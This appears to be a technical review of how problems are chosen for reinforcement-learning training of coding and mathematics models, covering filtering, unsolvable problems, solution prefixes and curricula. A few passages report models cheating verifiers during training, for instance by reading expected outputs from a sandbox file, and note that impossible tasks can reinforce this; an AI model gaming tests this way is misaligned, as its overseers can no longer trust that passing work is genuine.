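With groups of eight, a problem whose pass rate rises from 5% to 20% scores 0.41. One that rises from 55% to 92% scores 0.001, because the original model almost never failed all eight attempts. A problem that stays at 50% scores zero, even though it would give mixed groups throughout. To keep such problems in training, the method spreads a quarter of the selection probability evenly over the whole set.

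Ellison and colleagues compared the probe with other methods on mathematics, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and three runs of each method. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks, and the share of mixed groups counts all generated groups:

| Selection | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B mixed groups | 4B accuracy | 4B mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.7 | 45.8% | 48.1 | 53.4% |
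| Skipping unpromising problems | 38.2 | 53.3% | 48.6 | 59.8% |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5 | 47.1% | 48.7 | 54.8% |
| Probe | 39.5 | 60.7% | 49.7 | 67.2% |
| Probe and dynamic sampling | 40.1 | 62.8% | 50.2 | 68.9% |

On logic puzzles, the probe raised accuracy from 17.1 to 18.5 for the smaller model and from 21.1 to 22.3 for the larger one. For mathematics, it used 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run, mostly to measure every problem eight times. The smaller model matched the best accuracy of random selection after 68.5% of training, so even counting the probe, it needed about 17% fewer rollouts than a full ordinary run. A developer would have to recheck the scores after changing the model, the group size or the reward.

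### Returning problems to use

Dynamic sampling discards groups rather than problems, so a solved problem can come up again. If the policy has forgotten how to solve it, the new group will contain failures to learn from. A filter that permanently removes the problem lacks this safeguard. Baroian and Berger give forgetting as a theoretical reason to keep drawing some problems from the full set, since training only on problems of medium difficulty does not penalise a policy for getting worse at easy ones.

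In the mathematics stage of Nemotron-Cascade, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues removed problems after each pass through the data if the policy had solved them every time or never. They returned each unsolved problem with a probability of 10%, in case the policy had learned to solve it, and each solved problem with a probability of 1%, in case it no longer could. They report that about 90% of the training samples then gave a useful signal and that accuracy became much more stable. The filter uses results from training itself, so it needs far fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling.

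If each solved problem has a 1% chance of returning to training after every pass, the average wait is 100 passes, longer than most runs last. But out of 10,000 solved problems, about 100 return after each pass. That is enough to reveal widespread forgetting and partly correct it, though it does little to keep the model from forgetting how to solve any particular problem.

Removed problems may also be worth retrying because the filter misjudged them. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) studies this with models that answer questions by searching. Using four rollouts per question instead of eight led to about 17% more cases where a question that had looked too hard later became useful, and about 23% more cases where a question that had looked too easy did. The share of questions that were too easy grew to about 35% for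 a 1.7-billion-parameter model and nearly 50% for a 4-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, questions that were too hard remained the largest group throughout, so frequently returning all of them to training would have wasted many rollouts.

A gentler approach keeps every problem but gives some less weight. In *DRIFT*, Luo and colleagues track a running average of each problem's pass rate and weaken the reinforcement from correct answers when that average is very high or very low. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions and tool use but also changed several other parts of the method, so their results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

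Averaging reduces noise but makes the estimate slow to change. Suppose the old average counts for 80% and the latest group for 20%. If a problem's pass rate jumps from 10% to 90%, the average is only 49% after three more groups. If the problem comes up once per pass, the trainer will treat it as moderately difficult for three passes after the policy has mostly learned it.

### Slow rollouts and the cost of running tests

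Asynchronous training, in which the system keeps generating rollouts while it updates the policy, can bias training towards problems whose rollouts finish quickly. If the trainer closes a batch as soon as it has enough mixed groups, it is more likely to leave out groups with long rollouts, which may come from the problems that need the most reasoning. Bae and colleagues fill their batches with whichever suitable groups finish first, but begin each step with the problems they have visited least. This gives problems that were left out another chance, although a problem whose rollouts always finish late could still be excluded.

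Beam's training included contest problems as well as longer tasks such as software repair. Its median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. If these slow rollouts were spread at random, about 28% of groups of 16 would contain at least one. Reflection set deadlines by type of task, discarded rollouts that missed them, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished.

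Discarding rollouts that miss a deadline can distort the measured pass rate as well as the choice of problems. Suppose the policy solves a pair-counting problem in two of eight attempts, and three of the failures finish too late. Two of the remaining five attempts are correct, so the pass rate appears to be 40% instead of 25%. If the correct attempts had needed the longest reasoning and been discarded instead, the problem would look harder than it is, and the policy would learn mainly from its quick failures.

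For code, each discarded rollout also takes time to test. He and colleagues needed about 5.1 seconds of processor time per program. At that rate, testing the 8,192 rollouts of an unfiltered DAPO-sized step would take about 12 processor-hours, and testing the 27,300 rollouts in the 70% row of the earlier table would take about 39. The difference could be larger, because a verifier can stop at the first failed test but has to run every test on a correct program. Groups with only successes, which become more common as the policy improves, therefore take the longest to test. Predicting them in advance avoids both generating and testing their rollouts.

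Online filtering can also increase the share of problems with flawed tests, because sound problems drop out as the policy learns them. Suppose 3% of the problems have tests that give inconsistent verdicts, so their groups are always mixed, and all the other unsolved problems give mixed groups too. The flawed problems make up 3.3% of the groups that pass the filter when the policy reliably solves 10% of the set, and 10% when it solves 70%. Reflection examined rollouts after every round of experiments to see whether successes or failures came from faults in the tasks, and removed tasks when it found new ways of cheating the tests.

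## What to do with problems the model rarely or never solves

If all of the policy's attempts at a problem fail, the problem may be too hard for it, the statement or tests may be broken, the time limit may be impossible to meet, or the developer may have run too few rollouts to see a success. Developers try to find out why the attempts failed before deciding what to do, because a broken problem wastes rollouts for as long as it stays in the set, while a hard but sound one may teach the policy something it cannot yet do.

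### Why every attempt may fail

Many of these problems go unsolved only by chance, since a model with a low pass rate can easily fail a few rollouts in a row. A problem with a pass rate above 4.6% would produce at least one success in 64 rollouts more than 95% of the time, so after 64 failures a rate that high is unlikely. Chakma and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on mathematics and applied a published rule that set aside 218 hard problems because the model had earned no reward on them in at least one of five training runs. Given 128 new attempts at each, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

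A limit on response length can also cut off attempts that would have succeeded. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and between 11% and 28% of the rollouts at each step reached it. They doubled the limit after 23 steps, and fewer than 0.1% of rollouts then reached it. Zhu and colleagues observe that harder problems tend to need longer responses. A tight limit can therefore make a hard problem look impossible while barely affecting easy ones.

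Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists other reasons a task may look harder than it is. The prompt may lack information the model needs, or the software that formats the prompt may contain an error. Memory and time limits may be too strict, the sandbox may be faulty, or the question may have no solution.

The failed programs often reveal the cause. If the verifier cannot find a program in any of the eight responses, the format is probably at fault. If every program times out on the largest tests, the policy may be using a slow method, or the time limit may be impossible to meet. The developer can check the limit by running a fast solution in the same language on the same machine.

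If the programs all print the same answer but it differs from the stored one, the stored answer may be wrong. In the pair-counting problem, the correct answer for 200,000 threes and k = 6 is 19,999,900,000. If all eight programs print this but the stored answer is −1,474,936,480, the solution that produced the stored answer probably kept its total in a 32-bit integer. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the stored answer is wrong, because the policy could make the same overflow mistake in all eight programs. Here the stored answer must be wrong because a count cannot be negative.

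Reflection automated this kind of diagnosis for science questions. A language model reviewed each question together with its stored answer and several graded attempts. If the attempts agreed on a different answer, the stored one was suspect. If a rejected attempt made sense under another reading of the question, the question was ambiguous. If equivalent answers received different marks, the grading was unreliable. Questions with none of these faults counted as difficult. For software repair, Reflection also had language models examine groups of attempts that all failed, to see whether the cause was real difficulty, vague requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure.

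### What a solvability screen keeps and loses

A solvability screen, such as the one in Rufus-Air that uses GPT-OSS-120B, checks many of these things at once. The stronger model can succeed even once only if the statement contains enough information, the tests accept at least one program, and that program finishes within the time limit.

The screen also removes sound problems that the stronger model cannot solve or solves too rarely. If GPT-OSS-120B has a 2% pass rate on a problem, all four attempts fail 92% of the time, and all 16 attempts fail 72% of the time. Losing these problems matters more as the policy approaches the stronger model's level. Published scores on LiveCodeBench version 6 are 82.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.4% for the finished Rufus-Air model, though different teams measured them. Some of the problems that GPT-OSS-120B never solved may have been the ones the policy needed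 to overtake it.

Such a problem can be kept if several accepted human submissions pass the stored tests in the training sandbox, which shows that a solution exists. But the contestants saw the original statement. If the training set's copy is missing a diagram or a line of the input format, their programs will still pass, even though the policy lacks information it needs to solve the problem. A stronger model solving the problem from the same copy is better evidence that the statement is complete.

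Reflection used a similar method to screen tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal. It first ran a script containing the reference solution, but found that this could miss faults that a model would encounter while working on the task. It then discarded tasks that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts, though it acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task is impossible. When the strong model succeeded, another model checked whether it had cheated.

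Impossible problems waste compute, and Reflection warns, citing earlier work, that they can also lead to cheating. The reward calculation suggests how training could reinforce it. If no honest program can pass, the group's rewards have zero variance until one rollout tricks the verifier, for instance by reading the expected outputs from a file in the sandbox. In a group of eight, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and there is no honest success to reinforce instead. Reflection's model did discover new ways of cheating during training on software and terminal tasks, but Reflection does not report how many of these tasks were impossible.

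### Dropping, waiting or sampling more

Once a developer has reason to believe a problem is sound, the simplest choice is to drop it, as in the Skywork recipe. This saves rollouts but removes any chance for the policy to learn from the problem later.

Another choice is to keep the problem and wait, as Chang and colleagues did with code. The problem uses no compute until it is sampled, and then it takes a full group of 64 rollouts. Those rollouts are useful if training on other problems has by then improved the policy enough to solve it. Their run sampled only about 12% of the problems, and most of the unsolved ones never came up.

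A developer can also draw more rollouts. The table shows the chance of at least one success for different group sizes, and how many rollouts it takes to raise that chance to 95%:

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 80 rollouts | Rollouts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 29 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 80% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 33% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 8% | 2,995 |

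Large groups of rollouts are most useful for problems with pass rates of a few percent. Below about 0.5%, even 80 rollouts usually include no correct solution, and at exactly zero, no number of rollouts will produce one.

A large group does not find successes with less compute than several small ones, either. At a pass rate of 2%, one group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, and so do eight groups of 8 if the policy stays the same. But the large group is more likely to contain several successes to compare with the failures. It has at least two successes 37% of the time, compared with 1% for a single group of 8. The update then depends less on a single program, which may have passed by luck.

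### Training on the hardest problems with large groups

Zhu and colleagues built a two-stage training recipe around large groups and hard contest problems. They started with a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. This fine-tuned model tended to produce similar solutions, and it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the response limit. It also solved fewer Codeforces problems than larger models did when each model had ten attempts per problem.

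The first stage trained the model on about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty for 32 steps, with 8 rollouts per problem and a limit of 24,000 tokens. Its main purpose was to raise the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, so that the model would explore more approaches.

The second stage used the 175 problems in the paper's version of LiveCodeBench V6 and raised the limit to 32,000 tokens. The model trained on the 72 hardest problems for 64 steps, then on the 50 hardest for 32 steps, and finally on the 25 hardest for 32 steps. The paper gives the group size as 80 in its description of the method but as 64 in its abstract and experimental setup.

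The table compares the full recipe with versions that leave parts out. Scores are pass@1, and the two LiveCodeBench columns use problems from outside the training data:

| Training | LiveCodeBench 08–11 (166 problems) | LiveCodeBench V5 (167) | LeetCode contests (32) | Codeforces contests (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.578 | 0.115 |
| First stage | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.603 | 0.112 |
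| 9,000 mixed problems, longer limit | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.592 | 0.102 |
| All 175 problems, no difficulty filter | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.296 | 0.105 |
| Second stage only | 0.636 | 0.626 | 0.550 | 0.142 |
| Both stages | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.182 |
| Both stages, with 109 more hard problems | 0.712 | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.188 |

The score on LiveCodeBench V6 rose from 0.549 to 0.703, but the second stage trained on those problems, so the increase is not evidence that the model improved on new problems.

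On the two LiveCodeBench sets, the full recipe beat training on 9,000 mixed problems with the longer limit by only 2.3 and 0.9 percentage points. Its lead over fine-tuning alone was much larger. The main evidence for the hard stage comes from Codeforces, where the score rose from 0.115 to 0.182 with both stages but did not rise with mixed problems alone.

The Codeforces set has only 33 problems, and the gain means that the model solved an average of 6.0 of them per attempt, up from 3.8. For a score of 0.182, the standard error from the choice of problems could be as high as 6.7 points, the same size as the gain, though testing both models on the same problems removes some of this uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model solved 8 of the 33 problems within ten attempts, but they don't report this figure for the trained model, so the trained model may have solved the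 same problems more often rather than any new ones.

Zhu and colleagues found some further support for the result when they applied the recipe to a larger internal model, with groups of 16 in the first stage and 64 in the second. The model's Codeforces score fell from 0.155 to 0.123 after the first stage and rose to 0.194 after the second, while its LeetCode score went from 0.627 to 0.611 and then to 0.722. In both models, Codeforces scores improved only with training on the hard problems, although both models were tested on the same 33 Codeforces problems.

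The second stage changed both problem difficulty and group size, so neither experiment shows which one made the difference. Zhu and colleagues tested group size separately only when training on a single problem. The model learned faster with more rollouts, though each step took more compute. They believe that easy problems weaken the training signal and can make training unstable, which would explain the collapse of the run on all 175 problems. But solved problems mostly produce zero-variance groups, so easy problems alone may not explain it.

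### Showing the policy part of a solution

When even a large group contains no successful attempt, the developer can make the problem temporarily easier by writing simpler variants, or by giving the policy the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and having it write the rest. For pair counting, a short prefix might specify that the program should go through the list only once. A longer one might add that the program should count how often each number has appeared, leaving the policy to work out the lookup and write the code.

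Beliaev's method adjusts the length of the prefix during training. Every ten steps, it lengthens or shortens the prefixes to bring the policy's recent success rate closer to 50%. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. The updates exclude the prefix tokens, so the policy learns only from what it wrote. The prefixes shrink to nothing over the last fifth of training, and none of the tests use them.

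He trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, each with a solution written by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 held-out problems of the same difficulty. All the trained versions used the same amount of training compute:

| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO, groups of 8 | 30.1% |
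| Ordinary GRPO, groups of 16 | 31.7% |
| GRPO without the problems the model never solved | 30.8% |
| Prefixes of fixed lengths | 36.2% |
| Prefixes that shrink on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted towards 50% success | 48.2% |

Dropping the unsolved problems and doubling the group size made little difference, given that the scores have confidence intervals of about 3 points either way. Adding any kind of prefix helped more, and adjusting the prefix's length helped most. The gain over ordinary GRPO was larger for the smallest model (19.6% to 41.8%) than for the 4-billion-parameter model (54.9% to 64.1%).

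The 1.7-billion-parameter model also solved more problems, rather than just solving the same ones more reliably. Its pass@16 was 56.3%, compared with 35.1% after ordinary GRPO and 32.8% before training. Of the problems it had failed in all 16 attempts before training, it later solved about 17% in a single attempt without a prefix. Some of these probably had a low but nonzero pass rate from the start, and ordinary GRPO might also have taught it some of them.

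The comparison does not count the compute used to prepare the prefixes. Beliaev's procedure for setting their initial lengths and estimating each problem's difficulty takes about 37,000 rollouts, compared with about 123,000 for the training run. A developer needs to do this preparation only once for each model and problem set. Beliaev has not released the training code, which makes the results harder to check.

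He tested the method only on mathematics, and it may work less well on contest problems. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions contain step-by-step reasoning, but an accepted contest submission is usually just a program. Its first lines may only read the input, which provides no hint, and the next few may reveal the whole algorithm. A stronger model could supply the reasoning, but only for problems it can solve.

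### Learning from failed attempts

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracts a training signal from failed attempts. After each failure, the policy is prompted to predict, from the problem statement alone, what could go wrong. A frozen copy of the policy evaluates the same prediction, but also sees the failed attempt, information about the error, and the correct solution or answer. Training then moves the policy's token probabilities towards those of the copy. For example, if a pair-counting program had timed out, the copy would probably favour a warning that checking every pair is too slow.

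The policy doesn't have to write these warnings when it solves problems later. The same parameters produce both the warnings and the programs, so learning to predict a mistake may help the policy avoid it. This signal does not depend on differences in reward, so it is available even when every rollout in a group fails.

Zhang and colleagues combined the method with GRPO and trained models on a mixture of mathematics, coding and search tasks. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score from 55.4% to 63.9% on held-out LiveCodeBench problems and from 18.3% to 26.5% on OJBench, another contest benchmark. The 9-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 67.3% to 67.5% on LiveCodeBench and from 27.6% to 31.8% on OJBench.

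They also trained four models only on code and without dynamic sampling. For the 2-billion-parameter model, 98% of the groups contained only failures. With GRPO alone, its success rate on the training problems never exceeded 1.6% and ended at 0.0%. The rate reached 60.6% with the additional signal and the same number of rollouts.

The 60.6% is a training score, so it may overstate how well the model would do on new problems. The improvement also doesn't come from the failed attempts alone, because the frozen copy is given the correct solution or answer, which plain GRPO does not use. The jump from almost nothing to 60.6% may mean that the model had been failing for a simple reason, such as not submitting its program properly, rather than because it lacked the algorithms. The same may be true of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, which scored 2.4% on OJBench, less than the smaller model's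 3.7%, but reached 27.6% after ordinary GRPO.

### Whether some problems resist learning

The policy seems to improve very little on some problems even when it occasionally solves them. Zhu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on four LiveCodeBench problems, with groups of 8 attempts. In 60 steps, its pass rate rose to about 80% on two of them (from 15.6% and 22%) and from 12% to 36.7% on a third, but stayed at 12.5% on the fourth. At that pass rate, about two thirds of groups contain both successes and failures, so a lack of successes cannot be the whole explanation.

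Chen, He and Zhao (2026) described a set of such problems, which they called unlearnable. They calculated the direction in which each problem's correct answers push the model's parameters, and found that these directions differed more among the unlearnable problems than among easy ones. They took this as a sign that the model might not represent the unlearnable problems well enough to learn from them.

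In September 2026, Chakma and colleagues challenged this account with results from their five training runs on mathematics. They used the original division of the problems into easy, learnable and unlearnable. Over 100 steps, the average reward rose by 0.380 on the easy problems, 0.112 on the learnable ones and 0.042 (confidence interval 0.026 to 0.059) on the supposedly unlearnable ones. The model was therefore learning the supposedly unlearnable problems at a little over a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

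Part of that gap could reflect a lower starting point. In the model of training that Okonkwo and colleagues used, the same improvement that raises a 20% pass rate to 33% raises a 5% pass rate only to 9%, a gain about a third as large.

Which problems count as unlearnable also depends heavily on how researchers combine unreliable difficulty labels from several runs. The original rule selected 74 of the 292 hard problems, while another way of combining the five runs selected 228.

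Chakma and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for the proposed cause. The model had solved the hard problems less often, so the estimates of their directions were based on fewer correct answers and were noisier. In the original comparison, the easy problems appeared 2.3 times as similar to one another as the unlearnable ones did. When the comparison used 11 correct answers for every problem, this ratio fell to 1.5. Some difference remained, but only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct answers to be included, and those were probably the easier ones.

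A shortage of mixed groups does not fully explain why the model improved slowly on the unlearnable problems. These problems averaged 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for the learnable ones, but 22% of the hard problems in this part of the study produced at least as many as the learnable average, and the model still improved slowly on them. Dividing by the standard deviation did not weaken their updates either, since it gave the hard problems about 17% more weight than the easy ones when their groups were mixed.

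The dispute is not fully settled, partly because Chakma and colleagues limited training responses to 1,024 tokens, while the original code allowed 5,120 by default. They also could not rule out that the model's rare correct answers came from poor reasoning, which would give it little worth learning, because they had not saved the training responses. In code, the equivalent would be wrong programs that pass weak tests. If a few attempts at a contest problem regularly succeed but the pass rate does not rise, reading the successful programs is an easy way to check for this.

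## Whether the order of problems matters

A policy that always fails a problem at first may be able to solve it after training on easier ones. Some developers therefore plan a curriculum, a schedule that changes the difficulty of the problems during training, usually from easy to hard. Others draw problems at random throughout. Few experiments on code have compared the two approaches on the same problems, so it is often unclear whether a curriculum helped because of its order or because the model trained on a different selection of problems.

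### Arguments for and against starting with easy problems

The argument for starting with easy problems is that it produces more mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, when the policy later trains on hard ones. Suppose the policy solves a hard graph problem in 1% of its attempts. Only 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If training on easier graph problems raises the pass rate to 10%, 57% of groups are mixed, so the same number of rollouts gives about seven times as many useful groups.

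*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that trivial and easy examples helped a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model build core skills on reasoning tasks. On one task, a model trained only on the hardest examples scored 0% at every difficulty level. On another, hard-only training gave scores from 20.6% to 82.3%. These results support including easy problems, but they don't show that order matters, because a random mix also includes easy problems.

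One argument against starting with easy problems is that the policy may learn to favor methods that fail on harder ones. Entropy falls as training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose the training set contains an easy version of pair counting with at most 1,000 numbers, and seven of the policy's eight attempts pass by checking every pair. The eighth uses the table but fails because of a bug. The slow programs each get an advantage of +0.38 and the fast one gets −2.65, so the update makes the table method rarer. When the full problem with 200,000 numbers comes up later, the policy is less likely to try a method that is fast enough.

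Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* that hard problems in real collections often don't build meaningfully on the easy ones. Practice formatting strings, for example, may not help much with a network flow problem. In Zhu and colleagues' single-problem experiments, training on one contest problem barely changed the model's performance on others, although learning a hard problem could help with other hard ones.

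### Planned schedules and pass-rate windows

A planned curriculum sets the difficulty for each part of training in advance. A fixed pass-rate window, like those in the online filters described earlier, also selects harder problems as the policy improves, but without a schedule.

A planned order and a pass-rate window differ most when the policy learns faster or slower than expected. Suppose a plan switches from easy to medium problems at step 7,500, but the policy still succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at the easy ones. The plan switches anyway, while a window would keep supplying easy problems until their pass rates rose. A window also excludes any problem whose pass rate never falls within its limits. Because of these differences, a gain from a window is weak evidence that a planned order helps.

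### Kimi k1.5 and AceReason-Nemotron

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with both a planned curriculum and prioritised sampling. According to Sancaktar and colleagues, its developers set the stages by hand, from easy problems to harder ones, and sampled problems with lower success rates more often. If the chance of drawing a problem were proportional to its failure rate, one that the policy solved 25% of the time would come up three times as often as one it solved 75% of the time. A problem whose tests reject every program would come up most often, so this kind of sampling needs a good way to screen out unsolvable problems. It also changes how much practice the model gets on each problem, so its effects can't be attributed to order alone.

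Chen and colleagues trained AceReason-Nemotron on code in two stages and changed several settings between them. The temperature controls how varied the policy's word choices are.

| Setting | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems for the 7B model | DeepSeek-R1 failed at most 5 of 8 attempts | Full set, minus problems that had become relatively easy |
| Problems for the 14B model | DeepSeek-R1 failed at most 7 of 8 attempts | Full set, minus problems that had become relatively easy |
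| Response limit (tokens) | 24,000 | 32,768 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | Rising from 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | Rising from 8 to 16 |

The full set contained no problem that DeepSeek-R1 had failed eight times, so only the smaller model began with a limited range of difficulty. Over the two stages, scores on recent LiveCodeBench problems rose from 44.4% to 51.8% for the smaller model and from 58.6% to 61.1% for the larger one. There was no run on the same problems in random order, so these gains could come from the longer responses, the extra rollouts or more training rather than the order.

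The project tested two other kinds of order. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher accuracy when the response limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens than when the limit started at 16,000 or 24,000, although all three runs used the same data. Training on mathematics before code also gave better final results on code than starting with code, but the model received more training in total.

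### Meta's study of synthetic problems

Sancaktar and colleagues tested more directly whether the order of coding problems matters. They trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. All three wrote programs without a long chain of reasoning. The researchers used a version of GRPO that samples eight attempts at each problem and does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

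To test whether more real problems would help, researchers trained the Qwen3 model on 25,000 contest problems and, in separate runs, on 81,000. In both cases, progress on 454 LiveCodeBench problems levelled off early as the policy's entropy fell, and more than tripling the number of training problems brought no proportional gain. They suggest that the variety and structure of the problems, rather than their number, had become the limit.

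A language model, the teacher, then writes new problems. Each is inspired by a piece of code, either a solution to a contest problem or a random snippet of open-source code. Another model, the student, attempts the problem 32 times. The teacher receives the pass rate and examples of right and wrong answers, then writes a new version, making the problem harder if the pass rate is above 65% and easier if the student never succeeds. This continues for six rounds.

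In one example, the first problem is to count the combinations of dice rolls that add up to a given total, and the student solves it in seven of eight attempts. The next version limits the number of dice, and the pass rate drops to 25%. The researchers settled on 32 attempts because estimates from eight were too noisy. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight attempts and 9 with 32.

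GPT-OSS-120B served as both the teacher and the student, with more reasoning as the teacher. The pass rates therefore come from a much larger model than most of those being trained, so a problem that was easy for the student may have been hard for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

Revising problems over several rounds yielded about four times as many usable ones as writing the same number independently. Adding 20,000 of them to the 25,000 real problems made all three models improve faster and more steadily on LiveCodeBench, even though the number of training steps stayed the same and the models therefore saw each problem less often. Qwen3 also scored higher with the combined set than with the 81,000 real problems on every part of LiveCodeBench except the medium problems. Mathematics scores rose for the Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter model, but stayed level or fell slightly for Qwen3.

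Variety seems to explain part of the gain. Training on problems based on random code snippets improved the Qwen3 model more than training on equally difficult problems based on solutions to the contest problems already in the set. Training on synthetic problems alone matched training on real ones on LiveCodeBench overall, but most of the gain came on easy problems, and scores on medium ones fell. The researchers had kept every synthetic problem with a pass rate between 1% and 97%, and most of those were easy.

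A further experiment compared training on 20,000 problems of one type with training on 5,000 problems of each of four types. In the first type, the policy writes a function that fits a description and some examples. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or finds an input that makes a test fail. Training on all four types gave the Qwen3 model better mathematics scores and a higher pass@10 on LiveCodeBench, but a slightly lower pass@1.

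### Difficulty bands and schedules

To test whether easier versions help a model learn hard problems, Sancaktar and colleagues had the teacher simplify each hard problem twice. This gave 1,012 chains of three problems, or 3,036 problems in all. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that contains a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a network.

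The student's pass rate had to be between 0.81 and 0.91 for an easy problem, 0.41 and 0.59 for a medium one, and 0.05 and 0.16 for a hard one. For comparison, the researchers built a set of unrelated problems with the same spread of pass rates.

They trained the Qwen3 model for 40,000 steps with a soft schedule, which changes difficulty gradually, or a hard one, which changes it abruptly. The table gives the percentages of easy, medium and hard problems at each stage, with the averages for the whole run calculated from them:

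| Steps | Gradual schedule | Abrupt schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7,500 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| 7,500–17,500 | 15 / 80 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 |
| 17,500–30,000 | 15 / 40 / 45 | 5 / 5 / 90 |
| 30,000–40,000 | 5 / 15 / 80 | 5 / 5 / 90 |
| Whole run | 25 / 39 / 36 | 21 / 26 / 53 |

With both schedules, training on the chains helped the model solve more of the medium and hard training problems than training on the unrelated set. The gradual schedule, which kept easy problems in use for longer, gave higher solve rates in training. These gains hardly carried over to the benchmarks, where the chains gave a modest improvement with the abrupt schedule and inconsistent results with the gradual schedule or an even mix throughout.

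On average, the abrupt schedule drew 53% of its problems from the hard band, compared with 33% for an even mix (last row). The two runs therefore differed in how much the model practiced on hard problems as well as when, which complicates any comparison between schedules.

Difficulty alone had a clear effect when Sancaktar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3, each on 3,036 problems from a single difficulty band. Easy problems gave the fastest early gains. Medium problems were slightly slower but gave equal or better results overall, with higher scores on medium and hard benchmark problems. Hard problems gave much slower progress and lower LiveCodeBench scores, because the model rarely earned a reward.

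The researchers then tried starting with harder problems, in case easy ones were using up the model's entropy. They used broader bands, with 10,000 easy problems (pass rates of 0.85 to 0.97), 7,479 easy-medium ones (0.61 to 0.85), 5,268 medium ones (0.26 to 0.61) and 2,220 hard ones (0.10 to 0.26). These shares follow from the sampling weights:

| Order | Easy | Easy-medium | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
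| Easy, medium, hard | 34% | 0% | 38% | 28% |
| Hard, medium, easy | 28% | 0% | 38% | 34% |
| Medium, easy-medium | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% |

Starting with easy problems gave fast progress and good scores on easy benchmark problems, but weaker scores on harder ones. Starting with medium problems gave more balanced results, with higher scores on medium benchmark problems but only limited gains on hard ones. An even mix did poorly because the easy problems dominated training.

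The medium-first run may have done well because of the medium problems themselves rather than because they came first. It trained only on medium problems for the first 17,500 steps. After it switched to easier ones, its scores on medium and hard benchmark problems stopped rising and sometimes fell. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the medium-first order is better than training on medium problems alone.

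Comparing the easy-first and hard-first schedules would be a better test of order, since they use nearly the same mix of problems in opposite order. But the researchers mainly compared the hard-first schedule with the medium-first one. The model learned slightly more slowly on the hard-first schedule, and its results varied much more between repeated runs, probably because early progress depended on rare successes.

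### Other tests on code

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on coding problems from APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. Random order gave an average pass@1 of 58.1% across five benchmarks. Ordering the problems from easy to hard by human labels gave 58.9%, and a schedule based on the complexity of the reference solutions gave 59.3%. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 18.7%, 19.1% and 19.8%, respectively, and the smallest model did better with random order than with either schedule.

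Human difficulty labels poorly predicted which problems these models could solve easily. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 16 attempts at 59.6% of the problems labelled introductory.

Yin and colleagues instead ranked problems by the model's own pass rate and divided them into three stages. They also had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the problems that the policy never solved, adding explanations and pseudocode. To soften the jumps between stages, they drew part of each batch from the current stage and the rest at random from the whole set. They tested several proportions on the 3-billion-parameter model, with the rewritten problems in every run:

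| Drawn from the current stage | Average pass@1, five benchmarks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (random order) | 64.25% | 23.03% |
| 20% | 65.10% | 23.98% |
| 40% | 65.24% | 24.64% |
| 60% | 66.50% | 25.59% |
| 80% | 64.30% | 23.51% |
| 100% (strict stages) | 64.30% | 24.64% |

If the three stages had equal numbers of problems and equal lengths, every row used each difficulty level equally often, and the comparison would be close to a test of order alone. Strict stages did no better than random order on average, though they were 1.6 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. The 60% mixture beat random order by 2.25 points on average. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a balance between concentrating on one level and remembering the others.

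The peak at 60% is hard to interpret because the advantage almost disappears at 80%. Five repeated runs at 60% scored between 65.8% and 66.5%, so the high score was not luck. But the other proportions apparently had one run each, and the researchers chose 60% using the same benchmarks on which they report their results.

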